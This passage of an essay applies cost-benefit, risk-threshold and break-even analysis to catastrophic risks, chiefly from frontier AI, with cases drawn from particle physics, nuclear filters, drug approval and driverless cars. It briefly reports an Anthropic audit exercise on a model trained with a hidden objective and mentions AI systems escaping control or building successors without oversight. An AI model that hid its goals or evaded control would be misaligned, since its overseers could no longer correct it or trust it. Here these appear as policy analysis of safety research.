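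Posner's $50,000 per life is hard to defend. It rests on the conjecture that people pay less per unit of risk when the risk is tiny, but under the standard theory, payment is nearly proportional to risk at that scale. Johnson objects that a person is equally dead whatever the odds were beforehand. At $5 million per life, the expected loss is about $30 billion, far more than any benefit either writer imagined.

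Both versions assume a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster per year, which is the least reliable number in the calculation. If Posner's other figures stay the same, a chance of 1 in 100 million gives the project a net benefit of $350 million, and a chance of 1 in a million gives it a net loss of $4.6 billion. Both machines have since run for years without harm, but this is almost no evidence about which probability was right, because a safe decade was nearly certain under all three.

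Johnson also shows the problem with treating the end of the world as an infinite loss. Two physicists had concluded that black holes from the Geneva machine posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The expected loss is zero if that means a probability of zero, but infinite if it means one in a trillion. Their conclusion therefore supports both ignoring the danger and paying anything to stop it.

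The physics kept changing too. The conclusion was always that the experiment was safe, but the reasons for it kept failing. In 1999 physicists ruled out black holes because no foreseeable accelerator had enough energy to make one. By 2001 theorists had found that the Geneva accelerator might make them. The next argument was that any black holes would evaporate, but a leading expert questioned that in 2004. By 2008 the case for safety rested partly on the survival of certain dense stars.

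Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew a general lesson from cases like this one. An estimate of a very small risk has to include the chance that the argument behind it is wrong:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is right) × P(right) + P(disaster if it is wrong) × P(wrong)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The same correction would apply if an AI developer reported a one-in-a-billion chance of its model helping to cause a pandemic, and AI safety testing is a much younger field than particle physics.

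### Limits instead of totals

Several industries set a limit on the risk of rare disasters instead of putting a money value on them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. Under American aviation rules, a failure that prevents a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

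Unlike a cost-benefit test, a limit applies however large the benefit of exceeding it. At Britain's value of roughly £2 million per death prevented, a 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death counts as a cost of only £200 a year to the person who bears it. Cost-benefit analysis would let a power station impose that risk, or one ten times as great, if its electricity were valuable enough, but the limit would not. Costs and benefits still matter when officials choose the limit and in the middle band.

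For frontier models, a limit might be that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than a fixed amount. But someone has to estimate that chance to apply the limit, and the estimate is unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using such limits, called risk thresholds, mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches them. The developer decides how much risk is too much, maps out how a model could cause the harm, and works out which abilities would push the risk past the limit. Testers can then check whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, which is much easier than estimating how many people will die if it can.

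Fixing limits in advance still requires guessing how much risk an ability creates, but it prevents a company from deciding, after spending billions on training, that the risk it has just found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues warn, though, that a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates, and they would let those estimates inform release decisions but not settle them.

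Someone also has to choose the limit, which again means deciding how much benefit justifies how much danger. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make that decision. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it lets the developers choose the thresholds.

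## Can a rule be judged when nobody can estimate the risk?

Calculating an expected loss or applying a risk limit requires a probability, and published guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe differ a thousandfold. In break-even analysis, an agency instead starts with the cost of a rule, which it can usually estimate, and calculates how large the unknown benefit must be to match it. Officials then judge whether the real benefit is likely to be above that amount. In its 2003 Circular A-4, OMB recommends this method, which it also calls threshold analysis, when effects that an agency can't quantify are likely to be important.

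OMB's draft of the circular told agencies not to use unquantified effects as "trump cards", especially where the quantified effects overwhelmingly favoured one option. The Center for Effective Government, in *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, objected that unmonetized benefits would then count only after the monetized ones had already justified a rule. The final circular leaves the weighing to agencies' professional judgment, but an agency must explain its choice when unquantified effects change it.

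### A testing rule for frontier models

Suppose a rule requires outside tests of frontier models and costs $100 million a year. At $13 million per life, it has to save about 7.7 lives a year on average, so for an event of a given size:

cut needed in the yearly chance = $100 million ÷ (deaths × $13 million)

| Deaths in the event | Cut needed in its yearly chance | Share of events the rule must prevent if the yearly chance is 1 in 100 | Same, if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 |
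|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.4 percentage points | impossible | impossible |
| 10,000 | 0.077 percentage points | 7.7% | 77% |
| 1 million | 0.00077 percentage points | 0.077% | 0.77% |

The answer depends on how large an event the official assumes. For a poisoning that kills 50 people, the official would reject the rule, because it would be worth its cost only if such attacks happened at least every six or seven years and the tests stopped all of them. An official who assumes an engineered pandemic would approve it, because the tests would need to lower the yearly chance by only 1 in 130,000. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly without needing to know anything about AI.

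A real rule would affect events of several sizes, and an analyst can add up the expected lives saved. If the tests cut the yearly chance of a 50-death event by 2 percentage points, they save one life a year. Cutting the chance of a 10,000-death event by 0.02 points saves two, and cutting the chance of a million-death event by 0.0005 points saves five. The total of eight lives is just enough, but five of them come from the million-death event, which is the least understood.

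The eight deaths could also occur separately. If the tests covered how models reply to suicidal users, preventing eight of the roughly 49,000 American suicides a year would justify the rule's entire cost.

### The event sizes in AI laws

Legislators have also had to choose how much harm an event must cause to meet their thresholds. California's 2025 law on frontier models defines a catastrophic risk partly by an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used "mass casualties" or $500 million.

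At the usual values, the casualty thresholds in these definitions are worth less than the $1 billion damage threshold. Fifty deaths come to $650 million. Fifty serious injuries come to only about $109 million at the value NHTSA used for automatic braking, so the testing rule would have to prevent nearly one such incident every year to break even. For an incident that does $1 billion of damage and hurts nobody, the rule would have to cut the annual probability by 10 percentage points.

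A $100 million rule that prevented only incidents at these thresholds would probably fail a cost-benefit test. But the thresholds mark the smallest incidents that the laws treat as catastrophic, so an analyst who treats them as typical will undervalue the rule. Much larger losses have happened without AI. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage worldwide. If an attack did that much damage in the United States alone, the testing rule would break even by cutting the yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point.

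### Terrorism

After 2001 the Department of Homeland Security had to justify rules whose benefit was preventing terrorist attacks, and break-even analysis became a common way to do it. One rule made travellers, including American citizens, show a passport or similar document when they entered the country by land from Canada or Mexico. In 2008 Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation used a commercial model to estimate the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued casualties. They calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it cut that loss by 7 to 13 percent. If the model overstated the risk by a factor of two, the rule would have to cut the loss by 14 to 26 percent.

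This is a better use of the method than picking a single frightening event, because the model covered many kinds of attack and its makers had no stake in the border rule. It also let people who know about borders discuss whether document checks would stop roughly one attack in ten. For frontier AI, an analyst would first have to estimate the yearly losses.

The method can also count against safety spending. In 2011 John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied it to the increase in American homeland security spending since 2001, which they put at more than $75 billion a year. They calculated that the increase would be justified only if it prevented 1,667 attacks a year like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010, or more than four a day. The choice of attack matters as much here as it does in the AI example. If each attack would have cost $200 billion, a high estimate of the cost of the 11 September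 2001 attacks, preventing one every two or three years would be enough.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act requires internet platforms to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The Online Safety Act* (2024) estimates its cost at £2.97 billion over ten years, most of it for extra content moderation. Officials could not predict how much harm the Act would prevent, because similar laws abroad had not started or had not been fully evaluated. They valued seven kinds of online harm at £254 billion over the same period and calculated that the Act would break even if it reduced those harms by 1.3 percent (0.9 to 1.7 percent, depending on the cost estimate).

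The required cut is as low as 1.3 percent largely because cyberstalking accounts for £218 billion of the £254 billion. If cyberstalking were left out, the Act would have to cut the other six harms by about 9 percent. The calculation also assumes the same percentage cut in every harm, but cyberstalking may be one of the hardest to reduce. Moderators can do more about a public post advertising drugs than about a former partner who sends threats in private messages.

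The threshold had also fallen earlier, from 3.1 percent in the UK government's *The Online Safety Bill*, the assessment of the draft law, to 2.1 percent in the 2022 assessment, according to the government's *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024). It fell even though the benefit needed to cover the costs rose over the same period from about £201 million a year to £345 million. The department attributes the latest fall to new Home Office values for the harms, particularly cyberstalking, so the fall does not reflect new evidence about whether the Act would work.

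The department calls its estimate "very conservative" because the £254 billion leaves out harms such as radicalisation and children's exposure to pornography. But the costs also leave out any loss of free expression, privacy or innovation, which the assessment discusses but does not quantify. Someone who worries mainly about censorship could reasonably say that the true threshold is higher than 1.3 percent.

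The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Online Safety Act 2023 RPC opinion*, an independent review of the assessment, rates the cost-benefit analysis "Satisfactory" and notes that officials analysed only their preferred option. This is a serious gap because a low threshold for the whole Act doesn't show whether a cheaper version would have prevented nearly as much harm.

### Filters on nuclear reactors

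Three reactors at Fukushima melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. The United States had 31 reactors with similar designs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether to change them. In a severe accident, operators may have to release gas from the containment, the structure around the reactor, to stop it from bursting. The NRC's staff considered making the vents strong enough to work after the core had melted, and also adding filters to catch radioactive material. The table gives the results per reactor from the NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, sent to the commissioners in November 2012. The last row is calculated from the staff's figures.

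| | Stronger vents | Stronger vents with filters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.03 million | $16.1 million |
| Benefit, with one severe accident per 50,000 years of reactor operation | $0.78 million | $1.34 million |
| Net result | −$1.25 million | −$14.8 million |
| Net result if accidents are ten times as likely | +$5.7 million | −$2.7 million |
| Accident rate needed to break even | 2.6 times the staff's estimate | 12 times the staff's estimate |

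Filters would therefore be worth their cost only if the 31 reactors had a severe accident about every 130 years, instead of every 1,600. That is close to the historical rate. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a total of roughly 14,500 years, with core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 4,800 years of operation, and the filters break even at one per 4,200. The comparison is rough, since no American plant has Chernobyl's design and the staff assumed that other safety improvements after Fukushima were already in place. But it shows how much the result depended on the accident rate.

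The damage from an accident and the cost of filters were also uncertain. In a harsher simulation with $33 billion of damage outside the plant, avoided property losses alone were worth $11.6 million per reactor. But some of the people the staff consulted thought filters could cost two or three times the estimate.

The staff recommended filters although they admitted that the measured benefits did not exceed the costs. They relied on reasons they had not priced. An earlier study of one such plant had estimated that containment had about a 75 percent chance of failing if the core melted, so public safety depended heavily on preventing a meltdown. The staff wanted a second barrier that would work even if their estimates of the first were wrong. Filters would also reduce the need for evacuations, and most other countries with these reactors had required filters or planned to.

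The commissioners accepted part of the recommendation. They ordered stronger vents at all 31 reactors and told the staff to prepare a separate rule on filtering, as NRC chair Macfarlane (2013) explained in a letter to Congress. *US orders its nuclear sites to upgrade vents* (Daly, 2013) reports that utilities had called filters unnecessary and expensive. The stronger vents had also failed the staff's calculation, though by much less, so the commissioners too had to rely on something beyond the measured figures.

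They were uneasy about doing so. Before the vote, the NRC had asked its staff for a list of past cases in which unquantified reasons had outweighed a failing calculation. Afterwards it ordered a paper on when staff could use such reasons, which Satorius (2014) delivered as *Qualitative Consideration of Factors in the Development of Regulatory Analyses*. In August 2015 the commissioners dropped the filtering rule, voting 3 to 1 against even asking for public comment on it. Massachusetts senator Markey's office (2015) condemned the decision.

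The staff never explicitly published a break-even accident rate. Doing so would have let the commissioners argue about whether the true rate might be 12 times the estimate, which is a narrower question than how much a second barrier is worth.

### Should agencies guess the missing number?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, when agencies often used break-even analysis. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) defends it as a disciplined way to decide when information is missing. In *Nonquantifiable*, Sunstein (2013) says it works best when the agency can set a lower or upper limit on the missing benefit. The rule passes if the lower limit is above the break-even point and fails if the upper limit is below it. The agency is stuck only when the break-even point lies between the two.

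A 2012 Justice Department rule against rape in prisons shows how well break-even analysis can work. The rule cost about $470 million a year, and the department calculated that preventing fewer than 2,000 of the most serious assaults would justify it. Surveys suggested that more than 200,000 people a year were sexually abused in custody, so the rule needed to make only a small difference to a problem of known size. No comparable survey exists for AI catastrophes. Someone who is confident that AI will cause 50-death attacks less than once every six or seven years can reject a rule aimed only at those attacks. But there is no lower limit above zero that everyone accepts for the likelihood of the million-death event.

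In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, Masur and Posner (2016) ask how an agency can know that a rule passes a cost-benefit test if it leaves some benefits without a value. They want agencies to put numbers on those benefits even when the evidence is poor. They think leaving them unquantified may lead to too little regulation in some cases and too much in others. The practice is common. Of 30 major rules that OMB reviewed in fiscal year 2023, 36.7 percent left either costs or benefits unquantified, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

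Their proposal has an advantage over break-even analysis because other people can check a guess later. Suppose an agency estimates that its testing rule will stop one in 50 of the releases that could lead to disaster. After three years, it can look at how many models failed the tests and what the developers did next, and revise the estimate. A break-even figure comes only from the cost and the assumed harm, so evidence about how well the rule works will never change it. An agency that adopts the rule has already made an implicit guess, since it must believe that the true benefit is above the break-even point.

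A guess can look more reliable than it is in a table of net benefits. Coates, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, examined six financial rules, including capital requirements for banks, and concluded that quantified analysis of them could be no more than "guesstimated". Like many AI disasters, banking crises are rare and depend on how firms react to the rules. Sunstein, in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, accepts that full cost-benefit analysis may be impossible where officials can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, but still considers break-even analysis a useful test there.

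The disagreement is smaller when researchers could find the number but have not yet done so. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes break-even analysis unless it diverts money and attention from measuring benefits properly, and points out that federal funding has often made such measurement possible. Even where the data are best, the gaps are large. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden 2019) examined 45 EPA analyses and found that four fifths left out benefits that the agency itself had described as important or potentially important. For AI, researchers could find some of the missing numbers, such as how often testers find a dangerous ability that a model has, but not the yearly chance of a million deaths.

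Farber (2022) warns in *Unquantified Benefits* that better analysis also takes staff time and delays good rules. He notes that Congress sometimes supplies the judgment an agency needs when it cannot quantify a risk. When EPA recently could not quantify some risks, it relied on a congressional policy of protecting the most vulnerable people. Congress could do the same for AI by specifying in a statute how cautious an agency should be about AI disasters.

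### Can a break-even figure justify anything?

Critics of break-even analysis say that an agency can get the answer it wants by choosing a large enough disaster, and for extinction they are right. If all 340 million Americans would die, the $100 million testing rule breaks even by cutting the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 44 million. A rule that cost $10 billion a year would need a cut of only 1 in 440,000. Nobody can tell a cut of that size from no cut at all, so the calculation would approve almost any rule, including one that did nothing. It would also give the same result for two rules with the same cost, even if only one worked.

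The objection is weaker for smaller events, where the method often rejects rules, as it did with the nuclear filters. An agency can also make the method harder to abuse by publishing the whole range of event sizes instead of one and by applying it separately to each addition to a rule. If a stricter version of the testing rule costs $250 million a year, the extra $150 million has to save about 11.5 more lives a year, even though the basic version passed easily.

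The most useful change is to state the result as how effective the rule has to be. Take the million-death event and suppose that its yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 and that developers covered by the rule account for half of it. The tests then have to prevent about 15 percent of the disasters those developers would otherwise cause. The 1 in 10,000 is still a guess, but researchers can gather evidence on the 15 percent. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could not see the model's internals or training data, failed. A regulator could run similar exercises with hidden dangerous abilities. It would still have to find out how often developers change or cancel a release after a bad result.

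## What does delay cost, and how should it be counted?

In Section 8, the only cost of the $100 million testing rule was the money developers spend on tests. If the tests also delay a useful model, people go without its benefits in the meantime. Analysts use the term "benefits forgone" for gains that people lose because a rule delays or prevents a product. An agency can value any resulting deaths at the usual VSL.

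Suppose a rule holds back a medical tool for 90 days, and the tool would prevent 1,000 deaths a year:

lives lost to the wait = 1,000 × 90 ÷ 365 = 247

The 247 lives lost to the delay are worth about $3.2 billion at $13 million each. The delay is still worthwhile if it prevents more than 247 expected deaths from other causes. If the danger is an event that would kill 100,000 people, the delay has to lower its probability by more than 247 ÷ 100,000, or about 0.25 percentage points. The VSL does not affect this comparison because it multiplies both sides.

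The figure of 1,000 deaths a year can overstate the harm of delay, because people often already have an older version of the tool. If last year's model prevents 900 of those deaths, waiting leads to only about 25 more deaths, and it has to reduce the risk by only 0.025 points to be justified.

If hospitals take ten years to adopt a new tool and a 90-day wait pushes the whole process back by 90 days, the losses still add up to 247 lives. Very few of those deaths would occur during the wait itself, because few hospitals would have used the tool that early. Most would come later and so count for less after discounting. If hospitals can use the 90 days to train staff and connect their records, much of the loss disappears.

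### A wait before new models help to build the next ones

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, sets out principles for legislation on frontier models, including a mandatory waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. During that period, a developer could not use a new model to make later models more capable, but the wait would not keep the model from patients or customers. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

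The loss would therefore come from future models arriving late. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how long the proposal would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The estimated delay is just 126 days because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

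As an illustration, the table converts their delays into numbers of lives. The last two columns are based on the assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived. About 170,000 people die worldwide each day.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to superintelligence | Lives lost if it would prevent 1,000 deaths a year | Lives lost if it would end all deaths | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even in the last case |
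|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | 101 | 6.3 million | 0.08 percentage points |
| 60 days | 126 days | 345 | 21 million | 0.26 percentage points |

The 21 million is an upper limit, since new medicines would still need trials and factories. If superintelligence prevented a tenth of deaths at first, the break-even cut for the 60-day wait would be 0.026 points. Amodei accepts that delay does harm. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

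Gould and Bostock wanted to show that the proposal would gain too little time. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and four months falls well short of that. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He calculates that the waits would total 84 days over six generations of models, and thinks the company should stop regardless of what its rivals do. These are fair complaints about the safety gained, but a short delay also costs little.

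How the company uses the time matters more. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay had helped it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that staff may use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. These uses are sensible, but nobody has estimated how much they lower the chance of a disaster, so they can't be compared with the 0.08 points in the table.

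A delay by one company also costs the world less than the table suggests if competitors keep going, because people get similar products from them at nearly the same time. The safety gain is smaller for the same reason, unless the competitors delay too.

Some other delays do hold back releases, including Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models and the voluntary 30-day government preview under Executive Order 14409. The first calculation applies to these delays. A 30-day delay to the tool that prevents 1,000 deaths a year would result in about 82 more deaths.

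### Driverless cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, used a model to compare allowing driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The early start saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. A small improvement prevents many deaths when it applies to a large share of all driving. The cars also improve with experience on the road, so an early start makes them safer sooner.

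At the time there was almost no crash record to check the model against, but there is now. By September 2025, cars run by Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 127 million miles without a driver. The company reported about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80 percent fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had in the same areas. In a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers estimated an 85 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes.

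The record is strong evidence on injuries but weak evidence on deaths. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only one or two over 127 million miles. Kalra and another RAND colleague calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with the usual statistical confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The record also comes from one company, which compares itself with a benchmark that its staff helped to develop. It covers a few mostly warm cities and leaves out freeways. Rare mistakes can also persist despite a good average. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

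Waymo drove about 31 million miles in three months in the summer of 2025. If its death rate was 80 percent below the national rate, a 90-day halt then would have led to about 0.3 more deaths. The estimate is much larger if a halt also delays the spread of driverless cars. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If driverless cars eventually do half of all American driving and avoid 80 percent of the deaths on those miles, they would save 15,600 lives a year. Pushing the whole path to that point back by 90 days would lose about 3,800 lives, or about 2,900 after discounting at 3 percent if the cars take 20 years to reach half of all driving.

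The cost of a short halt therefore depends almost entirely on whether it delays the whole rollout or only removes three months of small-scale service. Companies that need road experience to improve will lose more than companies waiting for factories or city permits. Starting early can also cause delay. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, Waymo's main rival at the time, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year.

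### Drug approval, the older dispute

Economists have been arguing about delay since Congress passed a 1962 law that made drug companies prove their products work. Congress passed it after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, with little sign that the remaining ones were better. Others called the gap between European and American approvals the "drug lag".

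Heart drugs called beta blockers were the best-known example. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, estimated in the 1970s that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. At that rate, about 2,500 people would die for each 90 days of delay. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. In 1981 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a similar drug, timolol, for people who had survived a heart attack, and estimates of the lives it would save ran from 7,000 to 10,000 a year. Wardell was right that this type of drug could save many lives, but wrong about practolol. An analyst who counts the lives that an unfinished AI tool would save can make the same mistake, because nobody yet knows whether the tool works as promised.

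The best evidence on the cost of delay comes from a change in 1992, when drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, in return for deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had cost 56,000 at most. By that reckoning, the old waits were too long. But the drugs still went through the same trials, and the reform mainly cut the time applications spent in a queue. Waiting in a queue produces no information about a drug or an AI model, so a rule that requires tests can avoid much of the cost of delay by paying for enough testers.

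Quick approval can also harm people. The painkiller Vioxx reached American patients in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. A team led by David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later.

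### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, whose 2025 model of safety spending appears in Section 6, earlier weighed the income lost by stopping AI against the risk of human extinction from using it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI raises income by 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society chooses how long to use AI before stopping for good, and it keeps the income it has gained.

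Another year of AI brings 10 percent more consumption and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. So people should stop when:

growth rate = yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life

The value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in that year. Jones starts the multiple at six, and it rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them while staying alive matters just as much. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, people should stop when the multiple reaches ten. How fast it gets there depends on θ, the measure from Section 6 of how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

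| θ | Years of AI before stopping | Chance of extinction by then | Consumption at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55 times |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 1.3 times |

If θ is 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. If θ is 2 or 3, they should stop within a few years. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start, because the right-hand side of the condition starts at 12 percent.

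The answer changes when AI also makes people live longer. Jones finds that if AI halves the death rate, a one-off extinction risk of roughly 25 to 30 percent can be acceptable even to people who care little about extra wealth, because they are weighing the risk of death against longer life. For example, if life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years and people discount future years at 1 percent, a life becomes worth a third more, so a gamble with a 25 percent chance of death breaks even.

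### Bostrom's case for going fairly fast

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper counts only the interests of people alive today.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

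(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

Those limits apply to a choice between now and never. With the option of waiting, safety work can lower the risk, but some people die before the launch. Bostrom's assumptions lead to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to:

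(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (s + m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1 in 40), m₁ is the yearly chance afterwards (1 in 1,400), and s is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The table's second column comes from this formula, and the waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk is now 5% | If it is now 20% | If it is now 50% |
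|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when safety work moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little when the work is very slow and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. Adding a 3 percent discount rate makes the centuries after a launch count for less, which lengthens most waits. With a 50 percent risk and no safety progress, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to never launching.

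In a fuller version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan is then usually to hurry until that point and pause before full deployment. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause ranges from nothing to about 16 months across the paper's eight scenarios. Safety tests improve the plan further if decision-makers launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. A wait after each new model, like Amodei's, at least comes when Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive.

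The model overstates the harm of delay by assuming a constant 1-in-40 chance of death each year. That implies about 200 million deaths a year, but about 62 million people actually die, or 0.75 percent of the population. Most people alive today are fairly young and decades from death, so far fewer of them would die during a short wait. If the risk falls 10 percent a year, using the actual death rate lowers the launch point from 19 percent to about 6 percent. If the risk is now 20 percent, the best wait becomes roughly ten years instead of eight months.

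Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy and lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might refuse a later, more necessary one. Work might move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that progress would jump dangerously when it ended. An analyst should treat these as effects of a badly designed rule and estimate them like any other effects.

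Critics mostly attack the premises. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model measures people's interests by length and quality of life and ignores what they want, including a future for people not yet born. Bostrom also doesn't discuss consent, whereas Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. The nearest counterpart to this requirement in economics is the compensation measure from Section 7.

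In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that governments clearly care about humanity's survival and plan for it. Bostrom replied that they spend much less on future generations than on present ones and often leave them with debt. He is right about the spending, but giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. If they had no weight, it would be no loss if everyone alive stopped having children.

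### The value of waiting when a mistake is permanent

Economists have known since the 1970s that waiting can have value when a decision is hard to undo and more information is coming. For example, suppose the tool that would prevent 1,000 deaths a year also has a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would kill 100,000 people. Ninety days of tests would have a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw if it exists.

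- If nobody can stop the harm once the tool is out, the flaw costs 1,000 expected lives. The tests save 500 of them and the wait costs 247, so waiting wins by 253 lives.
- If the developer would notice the flaw and withdraw the tool after 2,000 deaths, the flaw costs 20 expected lives. The tests save 10 of them, and waiting loses by 237 lives.

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, people have already downloaded. So for otherwise identical models, the case for testing before release is much stronger when the weights will be available to download.

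*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, builds this idea into a model of a whole economy. In the model, a new technology raises productivity in every industry that adopts it, but it might also cause a disaster, after which some industries could not go back to the old methods. Society learns over time how likely the disaster is, so the best path is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as years pass without a disaster. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption. This reverses the usual argument that the more useful AI is, the more a delay costs. Without regulation, companies adopt too fast because they don't bear all of the damage. A single tax on the technology helps but is generally not enough, because the risks differ between industries.

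The result depends on how society learns about dangers. Waiting is informative and sacrifices little if dangers come to light with time or through laboratory tests, but it teaches little if they appear only when many people use a technology. That is one reason RAND's early start did so well. Limited release is the obvious compromise, since a few thousand users can reveal common faults before the developer releases the technology to everyone. It is less useful against a rare misuse that needs only one user.

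Deaths during a wait are also permanent, so irreversibility doesn't automatically favour caution. An analyst has to compare the sizes of the two permanent losses and consider what could be learned by waiting. The loss from a mistake with an ordinary medical tool is often limited, so harm to the patients who are waiting should count heavily. If a system might escape human control, and an escape could not be corrected later, even a modest chance of learning something can justify a wait of months.

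### Does compliance spending itself kill people?

Some economists also count the deaths caused by the cost of compliance. Companies pass that cost on to customers, workers and shareholders, who then have less to spend on safer cars, better food or medical care, and a few of them die earlier. Broughel, who would replace the VSL with a much smaller number, applied this argument to AI for the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a think tank that generally opposes regulation. CEI's *Important question* puts the income loss that leads to one extra death at about $75 million. At that figure, a rule that costs more than $75 million per life saved causes more deaths than it prevents.

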